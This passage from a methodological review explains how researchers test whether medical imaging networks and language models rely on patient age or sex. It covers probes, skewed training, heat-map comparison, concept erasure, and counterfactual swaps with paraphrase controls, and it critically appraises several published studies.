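Those explanations are plausible, but the result doesn't rule out a shortcut. The correlation is nearly as large as the −0.224 that was taken as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-rays. The published *p*-value implies a sample of about a hundred networks, which gives a 95% interval for the correlation of roughly −0.36 to 0.02. The acne model could therefore have a shortcut as strong as the effusion model's.

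The *p*-value is also easy to misread because it depends on how many networks the team trained, so training more would make even a tiny effect significant. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the test detects a shortcut in a training setup but doesn't measure its size or impact. The test also becomes unreliable if changing λ barely changes the encoding, or if some age groups are too small to give stable error rates.

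### What their definition of a shortcut leaves out

Because age can be a risk factor, Brown and colleagues don't count every use of it as a shortcut. They define a shortcut as an effect of age (or another attribute) that changes fairness without considerably improving performance. The user decides how much improvement is considerable.

Brown and colleagues' definition of a shortcut differs from the usual one, which is a pattern that may fail in other patients or places. In the earlier example, the ill patients came from a geriatric ward and the healthy volunteers from a university. Using age greatly improves performance if the test patients come from the same two places, so by Brown and colleagues' definition it isn't a shortcut, even though the improvement would disappear in an ordinary clinic.

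The definition also leaves hard cases to judgement. In the invented hospital where older patients really are at higher risk, the model catches 90% of ill older patients and no ill younger ones at a cut-off of 40%. Its separation is very large, but its probabilities are correct and using age raises the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.92. Whether using age is a shortcut here depends on whether the user considers 0.05 a considerable improvement. The correlation between encoding and fairness can't be used to decide this because it leaves out performance. The team excluded networks with an AUROC below 0.8 and compared performance with fairness on separate graphs.

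### Skewing the training data on purpose

Researchers can also test whether a network can use sex as a shortcut by making sex a strong predictor of disease in the training data, then testing the network on patients for whom it isn't. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, did this with photoacoustic images, which a scanner produces by sending light into the body and recording the resulting sound waves. They used calf muscle images from 147 people to detect peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs.

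Every training set had 24 men and 24 women, and 24 ill and 24 healthy people. The team changed only how illness was divided between the sexes:

| Ill men per ill woman | Healthy women | Ill women | Healthy men | Ill men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| No ill women | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Networks trained on the balanced set did about equally well whatever the mix of test patients. Those trained without ill women had an AUROC 0.21 lower on a balanced test set than on one with the same skew as their training data. The networks also missed the disease in women more often as the training data became more skewed, though the average miss rates came from only 40 test patients and didn't rise at every step.

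In the most skewed set, "ill" and "male" are the same label, so a network trained on it cannot learn to tell them apart. The drop shows that a network can learn sex from these images easily enough that it could use it as a shortcut, but not how much it would do so if sex and illness were as weakly linked as they are in most clinics.

As Knopp and colleagues point out, the drop could also occur because the network was trained on too few ill women to learn what the disease looks like in women. Training on 20 healthy and 4 ill people of each sex could separate the two explanations. Ill women would then be as rare as in the third row of the table, but sex would no longer predict illness.

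Knopp and colleagues also retrained the last layer of their balanced disease network to predict sex. It reached an AUROC of 0.74, almost the same as the 0.75 of a network trained for sex from the start. This is an ordinary probe and shows only that the network encodes sex, although they describe it as evidence of shortcut learning. Their networks were pretrained on everyday photographs, and the team did not check how well those original features predicted sex. The interval around 0.74 is also wide, from 0.54 to 0.90.

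The Alzheimer's study by Achara and colleagues used a harsher version of this design, which reversed the link between sex and diagnosis in the test data. Their networks identified sex from the same collection of brain scans with F1 scores between 0.87 and 0.93. (F1 combines the share of a group that the network finds with the share of its predictions that are right, and 1 is perfect.) When the team skewed the training data, accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones. The F1 score fell more for Alzheimer's disease than for healthy ageing.

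In a later study by the same group, Achara and colleagues trained one network on an extremely skewed set of scans: 859 of healthy women, 21 of healthy men, 459 of men with Alzheimer's and only 8 of women with Alzheimer's. Those 8 scans came from two women. A network could hardly learn from two patients how the disease varies among women, so poor performance on women with Alzheimer's may have little to do with the network recognising their sex.

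### Comparing heat maps

If a disease network relies on sex, its heat maps (also called attribution maps) may resemble those of a network trained to identify sex. Achara and colleagues tested this in both studies.

The Alzheimer's study divided the brain into regions and ranked them by average heatmap value for a baseline network, a network trained on skewed data and a network trained to predict sex. It then subtracted the baseline's ranks from those of the other two networks and correlated the two sets of differences. For the two datasets skewed by sex, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 with one type of network, and 0.66 and 0.67 with another. For race, where the skew was milder, they were 0.32 and 0.08.

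The shared baseline inflates these figures. If the three networks' ranks were unrelated but equally spread out, the correlation would still be about 0.5, so a result of 0.59 is weak evidence.

The later study avoids the subtraction with a method called OSCAR:

1. Train a baseline network on data in which sex doesn't predict the disease, and another network to identify sex.
2. Make heat maps of the same test images with these two networks and the network under test.
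3. Divide each map into regions, rank them by average heat, and take each region's median rank over all the images.
4. Fit a line that predicts the tested network's ranks from the baseline's, and another that predicts the sex network's ranks from the baseline's.
5. Correlate what the two lines fail to explain.

The result, called a partial correlation, measures how much the tested network and the sex network resemble each other beyond what they both share with the baseline. For networks trained on heavily skewed data, the correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 for effusion in chest X-rays and was 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

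The chest X-ray training data had 4,975 images in each common combination of sex and diagnosis and 25 in each rare one. As the team raised the rare combinations to 2,000 images each, the partial correlation fell towards zero and accuracy improved in the group with the worst results. The probe's results changed much less. On one type of network, its AUROC for sex fell from 0.924 with the heaviest skew to 0.909 with balanced data. The partial correlation therefore tracked the shortcut better than the probe did in these experiments.

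Even a high partial correlation shows only that two networks respond to the same places. Fluid often collects at the base of the lungs, where breast tissue also appears on an X-ray. A network that detects fluid and one that identifies sex could both respond to that area while using different information. The baseline is meant to account for this overlap, but it may have learned shortcuts of its own. OSCAR also calculates *p*-values by shuffling the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions tend to have similar heat, which can make a result look more significant than it is.

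Achara and colleagues tried to improve the networks by reducing the influence of the regions that OSCAR had identified. In photographs of faces, where they had linked hair colour to gender, accuracy in the worst-off group rose from 21% to 75% for one network and from 17% to 38% for another. In chest X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% for the first network and fell from 35% to 33% for the second. They suggest that the effect was smaller because effusion has no fixed location in a chest X-ray, so changing the influence of particular regions targets the shortcut less precisely than in faces. For X-rays, the maps can support a suspicion that a model uses sex, but they don't locate the shortcut precisely enough to remove it.

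### Erasing age and sex from the features

Erasure means changing the features so that they no longer reveal age or sex, then measuring how the diagnosis changes. It can distinguish the two pneumonia models from the first section, which encoded sex equally well but differed in the weight they gave it in the score, 0 in the first and 2 in the second. Setting the sex feature to its average for every patient changes only the second model's scores.

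Real networks spread information about age and sex over hundreds of features. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes these features as little as possible while preventing a single-layer probe from recovering age or sex from the data used to fit LEACE. It removes every weighted sum of the features whose average differs between age or sex groups.

Askari and Golnari applied LEACE to two networks that turn chest X-rays into features, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They erased age, sex and race together and trained small diagnostic models on the features before and after. They then measured how often each model gave ill patients the label "no finding", and compared each age group with patients aged 60 to 80:

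| Age group | Network | Extra missed diagnoses before erasure | Extra missed diagnoses after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | BiomedCLIP | 16.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Under 40 | RAD-DINO | 13.6 points | 10.1 points |
| 40 to 60 | BiomedCLIP | 8.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 40 to 60 | RAD-DINO | 6.9 points | 5.1 points |

Erasure narrowed all four gaps but lowered AUROC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. The improvement for patients under 40 appeared in all three repetitions with BiomedCLIP, and its interval excluded zero for both networks, though three repetitions give only a rough interval. Because the team erased all three attributes at once, we can't attribute the change to age alone.

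After erasure, the features still contained much demographic information. A probe with an extra layer, which can find more complicated patterns, identified sex from RAD-DINO's features with an AUROC of 0.994. For age, the same kind of probe scored 0.692 on RAD-DINO and 0.561 on BiomedCLIP. BiomedCLIP lost more of its age information and its fairness improved more, but two networks are too few to establish a pattern.

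Erasure can also change the results of a model that never used age. Suppose the invented hospital's network produces two features, a disease signal and an age mark. The signal averages 1 in ill patients and 0 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The age mark is 1 for older patients and 0 for younger ones. A model that uses only the signal misses the same share of ill patients in both age groups.

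But 30% of older patients and 5% of younger ones are ill, so the signal averages 0.30 in the older group and 0.05 in the younger. A probe could use this difference to predict age, so LEACE has to remove it. The only combination left is signal − 0.25 × age mark, which averages 0.05 in both groups. At a cut-off of 0.5, a model that uses this combination misses 31% of ill younger patients and 40% of ill older ones, a gap that didn't exist before erasure.

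Something similar may have happened to the oldest patients in Askari and Golnari's study. Before erasure, the BiomedCLIP model's miss rate among ill patients was 2.7 points lower for those aged 80 and over than for those aged 60 to 80. After erasure, it was 3.5 points higher.

### A study in which erasure didn't narrow the gaps

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital. They fitted a line to predict each feature from an attribute, such as sex, and subtracted the prediction from the feature. They then retrained the diagnostic layer and measured the loss in AUROC, averaged over six networks and ten findings.

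| Attribute | How well a probe reads it | Loss in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUROC 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Age | explains 56% of the variation in age | 0.012 |
| Heart failure | AUROC 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was much easier to read from the model's features than heart failure, but removing it barely reduced performance. Across 24 attributes, the drop in performance depended mainly on how strongly the removed attribute was associated with the finding in the patients' records. That association explained about half the variation in the drops, and how strongly the features encoded the attribute explained less than one additional percentage point. This suggests that an easy way to set priorities is to begin with the attributes most strongly linked to the diagnosis in local data.

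Removing age, heart failure and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) together lowered the AUROC by 0.026 but did not narrow the gaps between sexes or age groups. The gaps widened by 0.0003 on average, with an interval from 0.0016 wider to 0.0010 narrower.

This result may differ from Askari and Golnari's because the two teams measured different gaps. Kim and colleagues compared the AUROC within each group, while Askari and Golnari counted missed diagnoses at a fixed threshold. If erasure raises every younger patient's score by the same amount, fewer ill younger patients fall below the threshold, but the AUROC among younger patients stays the same. The studies also used X-rays from different hospitals and erased different attributes, so this explanation needs testing on a single dataset.

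Both teams trained a new diagnostic layer after erasure, so these are retrained tests of the last step. They measure how much the erased information adds when that layer can adjust to its absence. To test an existing model, an auditor should pass the features left after erasure through the model's original last layer.

A model can also perform as well after erasure as before it while still relying on the attribute. In the OSCAR experiments, removing the direction that revealed sex did not affect the classification performance of the networks trained on skewed data, even though other results suggested that those networks used sex as a shortcut. Information about sex left in more complicated patterns could explain this, as it could for Askari and Golnari's RAD-DINO features.

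### When automatic detectors disagree

Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, present a toolkit that can run many such checks at once. It has more than 20 detectors of possible shortcuts, including probes, clustering methods and fairness measures. The researchers tested 13 detectors that need only a network's features, the diagnoses and the patients' demographic details.

On the CheXpert X-rays, 6 to 8 of the 13 detectors flagged sex, depending on the network, and 6 or 7 flagged age. On X-rays from the Boston hospital, 5 or 6 flagged sex and 5 flagged age. But three of the detectors also flagged every artificial dataset that contained no shortcut. Only 3 or 4 of the other 10 flagged age on CheXpert, and only 2 did on the Boston data.

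A fourth detector raised false alarms on all the shortcut-free datasets with 512 features per patient. At least one of the X-ray networks produces 768 features, so the number of detectors that flagged a shortcut in that network may still be too high. Cajas and colleagues found that requiring at least 7 of 12 detectors to agree eliminated false alarms in their artificial data. In the full Boston sample, no attribute reached that threshold.

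The detectors disagree partly because they detect different patterns. Probes found sex easily but missed race, which some of the other detectors flagged. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks encode race in a more complicated way. That is possible, but the clustering and fairness detectors could also be picking up something else that differs between the groups. On every network, the same detectors flagged age and race, even though the two attributes divide patients very differently. The team attributes this to reducing each result to a yes or no.

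A majority vote among these detectors would not show that a model relies on age or sex. Most of them test whether the model's features contain demographic information, so they can all correctly detect it in a model whose last layer ignores it. Cajas and colleagues describe a positive result as a sign of possible risk that needs further investigation. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) links the encoding of demographic information to fairness gaps across models, but that link doesn't show why any one model has a gap.

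### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what the tester can access and what claim they want to make. A hospital that bought a finished model may be able to obtain its features, but it usually can't retrain the model a hundred times.

| Test | Access needed | Claim that a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Features, plus each patient's age and sex | The features encode age or sex |
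| Probe compared with a network that has no medical training | The same, plus the second network's features | Training for the diagnosis may have strengthened the encoding |
| Inspection of the main directions in the features | Features, scores and diagnoses | Age or sex varies together with the disease score |
| Shortcut testing | Training data, training code and computing power for about a hundred runs | Fairness depends on how strongly this training setup encodes age or sex |
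| Deliberately skewed training | Training data with enough patients of each sex or age group, and several training runs | A network can learn this shortcut if the data encourage it |
| Comparison of heat maps | The model's internal calculations and two additional trained networks | The model responds to some of the same regions as a network that predicts sex |
| Erasure with the original last layer | Features and the last layer | This model's scores depend on the erased information, which may include part of the disease signal |
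| Erasure with a retrained last layer | Features and diagnoses for training | The erased information helps the diagnosis or affects fairness, even after the layer adjusts |
| Several automatic detectors | Features, diagnoses, and each patient's age and sex | The model deserves a closer look |

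## Removing and swapping age and sex in text given to language models

Hospitals have begun trying out language models, the programs behind chatbots, for tasks such as suggesting diagnoses and deciding which patients to treat first. Users of a commercial model usually can't see its internal numbers or retrain it, which rules out most of the tests in the previous section. They can still edit a written case and compare the model's answers. The main difficulty is that editing a patient's age or sex also changes the wording, and language models often give different answers when only the wording changes.

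### One case in four versions

Here is an invented case, followed by versions with the age and sex removed, the sex swapped, and the age and sex inserted into neutral text:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Margaret, a 72-year-old woman, has had chest tightness for two days. Her husband says she looks pale. |
| Removed | The patient has had chest tightness for two days. Their spouse says they look pale. |
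| Swapped | Martin, a 72-year-old man, has had chest tightness for two days. His wife says he looks pale. |
| Inserted | Patient: 72-year-old woman. The patient has had chest tightness for two days. Their spouse says they look pale. |

Comparing the original text with a version without the age or sex is an ordinary masking test. Swapping in a different age or sex avoids leaving an unusual gap in the text. The tester can also insert any age or sex into the same neutral case.

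The swap changes five words, and missing one can spoil the test. The case contradicts itself if "she" stays, and if "husband" stays it describes a man with a husband, which changes more than the patient's sex. Names also suggest age and race, which a new name may change too. *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of emergency triage (Young and Matthews, 2026), therefore replaced each name with one common in the same racial group.

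Swapping the sex in some cases produces a patient who is very rare in medical text, such as a man with heavy periods or a woman with prostate cancer, so the model may treat the case as a mistake. Young and Matthews excluded 22 such cases out of 9,368. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) excluded cases that mentioned ovarian or prostate cancer, sex-specific organs, menstruation or pregnancy. Sex can still matter in the remaining cases because many ordinary diseases are more common in one sex, so a model may be right to change its answer.

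Age is harder to swap because so much of a medical history depends on it. If a tester changes 78 to 25 and leaves "retired teacher, cataract surgery in 2015", the patient becomes implausible. Adding demographic details can cause the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a standard opening to 150 medical exam questions, and one of the resulting cases began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman".

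The mere presence of an inserted fact can also change the answer. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added single facts other than age or sex to 352 children's emergency cases. The models rated each case on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Adding "Language: English" changed the answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in 19% of cases, even though the prompt told it to ignore language. The same model gave identical answers in five repeated runs, so random variation doesn't explain the changes.

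Adding that the family needed an interpreter changed 26% of answers, slightly more than the 19% changed by the English line. But the English line mostly lowered urgency (14% of cases became less urgent and 5% more urgent), while the interpreter line mostly raised it (9% less urgent and 17% more urgent). Testers should therefore compare the inserted groups with each other as well as with the bare case, and report the direction of each change.

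Many teams use another language model to make the edits. Gourabathina and colleagues asked a small Llama model to swap the gender and make no other changes, but such a model may still reword something else. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) checked their edits with a program that lists every difference between two texts, then reviewed the notes by hand.

### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

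Even a perfect swap changes the wording of the text, which can itself change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, leaving out those where gender was clinically relevant. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence.

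Without the paraphrase, a reader would probably take 14.9% as evidence of gender bias. Yang and colleagues argue that the swap bundles two changes, a new gender and new words, and that testers need to estimate the effect of the words separately. Their method has four steps:

1. Swap the gender words and calculate what share of the text's tokens changed.
2. Ask another language model to paraphrase the original, changing about the same share of tokens while keeping the meaning. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and allowed it up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point.
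3. Run the model under test on the original, the swapped version and the paraphrase.
4. For each case, subtract the change caused by the paraphrase from the change caused by the swap, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

In one 58-token message about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changed a single token. The matching paraphrase changed "somewhat" to "fairly".

The gender swap and the paraphrase it is compared with have to be of similar size, because bigger paraphrases change more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of cases in which a Llama model changed its answer on whether patients could look after themselves at home rose from 6% to 14%. Almost any gender swap would therefore look harmless compared with a paraphrase that rewrites half the text, and a long edit would look harmful if the paraphrase changed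 only one word.

### Changes too small to flip an answer

The flip rate is the share of cases where the answer changes. It does not capture shifts in the model's probability that leave the answer the same. For example, if a swap lowers the model's probability that a patient should visit a clinic from 95% to 85%, the answer is still yes, so the case does not count as a flip.

Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities in each case. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence introduced earlier:

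KL = Σ *P* × log(*P* ÷ *Q*)

*P* is the probability of an answer before the edit, *Q* is its probability afterwards, and the sum covers every possible answer. For the patient above, KL is about 0.05 with natural logarithms. Its value depends on which version comes first, and it has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by averaging the KL divergences from each version to their average. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 to 1 and is about 0.02 for this patient.

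In the team's simulations, JSD detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. Its advantage was greatest when the model gave nearly every patient the same answer, because few answers could then flip. However, both measures need the model's probabilities, which are unavailable for some commercial models. Testers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this costs more and gives rougher estimates.

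### Testing the test

A strict comparison might miss even a large effect, so Yang and colleagues ran a positive control, a test where the swap should change the answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" Two Llama 3.1 models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more often than after a paraphrase.

As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older, which ought not to matter. The edit had no significant effect on any measure for the larger model. For the smaller one, the effect on KL was only just significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.046), and the effects on the other four measures were not significant.

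Aljohani and colleagues used a different positive control. They added signs of serious illness to the children's cases to check that a model with stable answers wasn't ignoring everything they added. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, their most stable model raised the urgency in every case.

### MedPerturb with a paraphrase control

Gourabathina and colleagues built MedPerturb, a dataset that includes 100 written cases in several versions. Some versions swap or remove the patient's gender, and others add hesitant words such as "maybe" or expressive ones such as "wow". Models answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as a lab test. The team concluded that changes to gender and style affected the models' decisions more than those of the human readers, who were medical students.

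Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with matched paraphrases and two Llama 3.1 models. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and both models, and lowered the significance threshold to about 0.004 to allow for the number of tests. Only five results were significant, all involving expressive language on the smaller model. Swapping or removing gender had no significant effect on either model.

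The results depended heavily on the choice of control. Hesitant and expressive language both seemed to have significant effects when the control was a short, irrelevant opening sentence. But those edits changed far more tokens than the opening sentence did, typically more than half the number in the original text. Gender edits had no significant effect on any measure with either control.

They also compared the edits with repeated runs of the unchanged case, since language models often choose their words partly at random. With ten runs per case, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including two gender swaps on the larger model. Twelve of the 14 showed no significant effect in the paraphrase comparison. The two comparisons use different statistics, so this doesn't isolate the effect of wording, but it suggests that a study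 with only a repeat-run control will tend to find too many effects.

### What the null results leave open

A non-significant difference between a gender swap and a paraphrase doesn't show that the model ignores gender. On the exam questions, the difference was 0.8 percentage points, and the published *p*-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.8 to 3.4 points, so a modest effect is still possible. A larger DeepSeek-R1 model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a significant difference (*p* = 0.038). The two results are compatible, because the larger model's difference of 1.4 points lies well inside the smaller model's interval.

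The MedPerturb comparison is weaker because it has only 100 cases. If a paraphrase changed five answers and a gender swap changed ten others, the difference would be about 1.3 standard errors from zero. To claim that gender has no important effect, a tester would need to set an equivalence margin, as in any other masking test.

The paraphrases may also change the meaning slightly, since a small change of wording in medical text can make a symptom sound worse or a patient sound less reliable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this would make their test too strict, because a gender effect would then have to exceed a real medical effect.

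Flip rates, KL and JSD also ignore the direction of a change. A paraphrase might raise the urgency assigned to some patients and lower it for just as many others, while changing men to women might lower it for nearly all the affected patients. Both edits could have the same flip rate, but only the swap would systematically disadvantage women.

This matters for another of the team's re-analyses, which covers 70 non-medical decisions about people. Changing a person's age from 60 to 100 roughly halved the larger Llama model's odds of a yes answer, on average. None of the eight age changes tested, including this one, had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase, but none of those tests accounted for direction.

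Yang and colleagues also have a test for whether swapping gender shifts a model's answers in a consistent direction. They used it on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, asking Qwen3 models to identify each person's profession. Swapping the gender changed answers more often than paraphrasing did, but by less than one percentage point. Yet changing a man to a woman lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40% on average, a highly significant effect. The test can therefore detect small biases in a consistent direction, but they did not apply it to gender in the medical cases.

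### Emergency triage: the same flip rate in a different direction

Young and Matthews audited five models using 9,346 pairs of cases based on emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The two cases in each pair had the same symptoms, vital signs and medicines, but a different gender and first name. Each model assigned every case an Emergency Severity Index level. All five gave the two cases different levels in more than 5% of pairs, the threshold the team had set in advance for random variation.

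The same study contains a better estimate of random variation. In a "blind" condition, the team removed the name, age and gender and made the pronouns neutral. This should have made the two cases in each pair identical, so any remaining flips would be noise.

| Model | Flips after a gender and name swap | Flips between blinded copies | Ratio of changes against women to changes against men, after the swap |
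|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, apparently identical cases produced about as many flips as swapped ones, or more. Their flip rates are therefore poor evidence that gender matters. (The models may be less consistent without the patient's age, so the blinded figures may overstate the noise in complete cases.)

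The direction of the changes is more persuasive. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in about 770 pairs and the man in about 360, while the changes in the blinded pairs split evenly. Random variation would not be expected to produce such an imbalance, so I think DeepSeek responds to gender or to gendered names. The difference was largest for chest pain, where the woman got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

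Young and Matthews also ran Gemini twice on 500 unchanged cases. The answers differed in two of the 499 valid pairs, so noise doesn't explain Gemini's 11.7% flip rate. They didn't repeat this check on the other four models or use a paraphrase control.

However, one of their extra tests, which replaced each name with another of the same gender and race (such as Keisha with Aaliyah), works much like a paraphrase. DeepSeek changed 9.9% of its answers, compared with 11.0% when only the gender words changed. But swapping names didn't shift the answers in a consistent direction (a ratio of 1.02), while changing the gender words still worked against women (1.57). This comparison therefore undermines the flip rate as evidence of bias but supports the finding about direction.

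Gemini's results for these extra tests are harder to interpret. Changing only the name altered 18.5% of its answers and changing only the gender altered 19.2%, both more than changing the two together did. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and gender stabilise the answer. A simpler explanation is that they ran the extra tests through a different provider and apparently compared the results with the original provider's answers, so differences between the two services could have raised both percentages.

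When the study's team removed names and gender from the cases given to DeepSeek but kept age, the ratio was 1.25. When they removed age as well, it was 1.00, so they concluded that age carried the remaining bias. But the first figure seems to compare stripped cases with the originals, which still stated the gender, while the second compares two identical blinded copies. Identical copies should give a ratio close to 1 whatever role age plays, so the drop may not be due to age.

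### Diagnosis lists and intensive-care notes

In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues asked four models for the five most likely diagnoses in each of 50 clinician-written cases, designed so that sex would not affect the initial diagnosis. At a medium temperature, the lists for the male and female versions differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek, 66% for Claude and 78% for ChatGPT.

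The team ran each version ten times and combined the answers into one list, which reduces random variation but doesn't measure it. They didn't compare two sets of runs from the same male case, or runs from a case and a paraphrase of it. This matters because the fourth and fifth most likely diagnoses can easily change between runs. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the overlap between ChatGPT's male and female lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50 (where 1 means the same five diagnoses), so random variation must account for part of the difference. To find out how much, the team could run each male case twenty times, combine each set of ten runs into a list, and compare the two lists.

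Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues tested eight models on 1,001 intensive-care notes from the same Boston hospital. The models predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care. The researchers changed the patient's age, gender or ethnicity one at a time. For age, they tried 20 values per patient, five from each of four age bands.

Age had the largest effect, and the models generally predicted longer stays for older patients. Gender and ethnicity had smaller average effects, although the flip rate reached 23% for some combinations of model and group. The study describes no paraphrase or repeat-run control. With full notes, the models put patients in the right one of four length-of-stay bands 29% of the time on average, barely better than the 25% or so expected from guessing. Changes in such predictions may reveal a stereotype but can't show much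 about how a useful model weighs age.

The largest study of this kind is by Omar and colleagues (2025). According to Young and Matthews, the study tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic, in 32 demographic variations, and collected 1.7 million answers. Aljohani and colleagues report that the models' recommendations differed by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity without medical justification. Neither Young and Matthews nor Aljohani and colleagues mention a control in which cases were paraphrased or run again unchanged. With so many answers, a consistent average difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be due to wording.

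### Which models and controls the studies used

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues tested six models, including two released in early 2026, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-4.7 Flash. They added six combinations of race and sex to each exam question and found that 20.3% of answers across the models differed from the answer without the addition. They had already run each original question ten times, so they could have estimated how often answers vary between identical runs, but they don't report that comparison.

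Their table gives answer-change rates of 31.3% for MiniMax and 48.7% for GLM. The six models' rates average 36%, so they can't measure the same thing as the overall 20.3%. They may be the share of questions where at least one of the six additions changed the answer.

| Study | Models and approximate release dates | Repeat-run control | Paraphrase control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, medical cases | Two DeepSeek-R1 models (2025), two Llama 3.1 models (2024) | Yes, for MedPerturb | Yes, matched for length |
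| Young and Matthews | Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-4.1-Nano, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small-3.2, Nemotron-3-Super (2025–2026) | On Gemini only | None described |
| Tsintsiper and colleagues | GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025), DeepSeek-chat (version not given) | None described | None described |
| Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues | Eight, including Llama 3.3 (2024), GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | None described | None described |
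| Deb Purkayastha and colleagues | Six, including MedGemma 27B (2025), MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-4.7 Flash (2026) | Repeat runs, but no comparison reported | None described |
| Aljohani and colleagues | Ten, including Qwen2.5 (2024), MedGemma and GPT-OSS (2025) | Yes | None described |

The leading models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than any of these, but they may not be more stable. In Yang and colleagues' exam test, the larger model changed fewer answers after either edit. Aljohani and colleagues found no such pattern. In their test, GPT-OSS-120B changed 41% of its answers after an added fact, compared with 16% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Further training on triage cases cut the smaller model's rate to 5%.

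### Giving the model only age and sex

A tester can also remove the medical evidence and leave only the patient's age and sex. For example, the tester might describe the patient only as a 72-year-old woman and ask for the probability that she has heart disease. Repeating this for men and for other ages shows how the model's estimates vary with age and sex alone. The tester can then compare those estimates with the disease rates in the clinic's own patients.

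Suppose a model estimates a 30% risk of a disease for men and 10% for women, while the true rates at the clinic are 20% and 15%. The model exaggerates the difference between the sexes, but this doesn't show how it will assess a patient with symptoms. If a test result multiplies the odds of disease by 20, a model that kept its starting estimates would raise the man's risk to 90% and the woman's to 69%. If it gives both of them 85%, the difference in its starting estimates no longer affects the answer. Testers therefore need to repeat the comparison after adding the medical evidence.

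Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues' results suggest that models rely more on each fact when they are given fewer facts. The team shortened the intensive-care notes to only demographics and vital signs. Changing a vital sign flipped an average of 22% of the models' predictions of death with the short notes, but only 4% with the full ones. A prompt containing only age and sex may similarly exaggerate their influence.

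Tsintsiper and colleagues gave models the medical evidence without the patient's sex and asked them to guess it. At the medium temperature, ChatGPT chose "female" 70% of the time and Gemini 36%. All four models labelled every psychiatry case female, but the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so results for a single specialty can rest on just one or two cases.

The form of the question also affected the answers. When the team allowed the models to decline to guess, ChatGPT declined every time. Testers who give a model only age and sex should try the prompt with and without the option to say there is too little information.

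## Acting on the result: keeping, removing, correcting and reporting

Testers have to decide whether to use the model as it is, correct its scores, retrain it or reject it. A masking result isn't enough to decide this, because a model can pass by inferring age from the scan, or fail only because its training data had no blank fields. Testers also need to measure, at least, how well the model separates ill from healthy patients of the same age and sex, and how well it performs at hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

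### A decision procedure

In the table below, "drop" means the whole confidence interval for the loss lies beyond the equivalence margin, and "no drop" means the whole interval lies inside it. If the interval crosses the margin, the test needs more patients.

"Stable" means the model's missed cases, false alarms and predicted risks in each age and sex group stay within limits the testers set in advance. AUROC isn't enough, because it stayed acceptable at the invented clinic where the model missed every younger patient who was ill. At least one outside hospital should also differ from the training hospital in how strongly age predicts the disease. Otherwise, an age shortcut will work equally well at both.

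| Masking | Same age and sex | Outside hospitals | Likely conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | Drop | Stable | The model uses the stated age or sex as a risk factor, and the link holds elsewhere | Keep the input and check that every group benefits |
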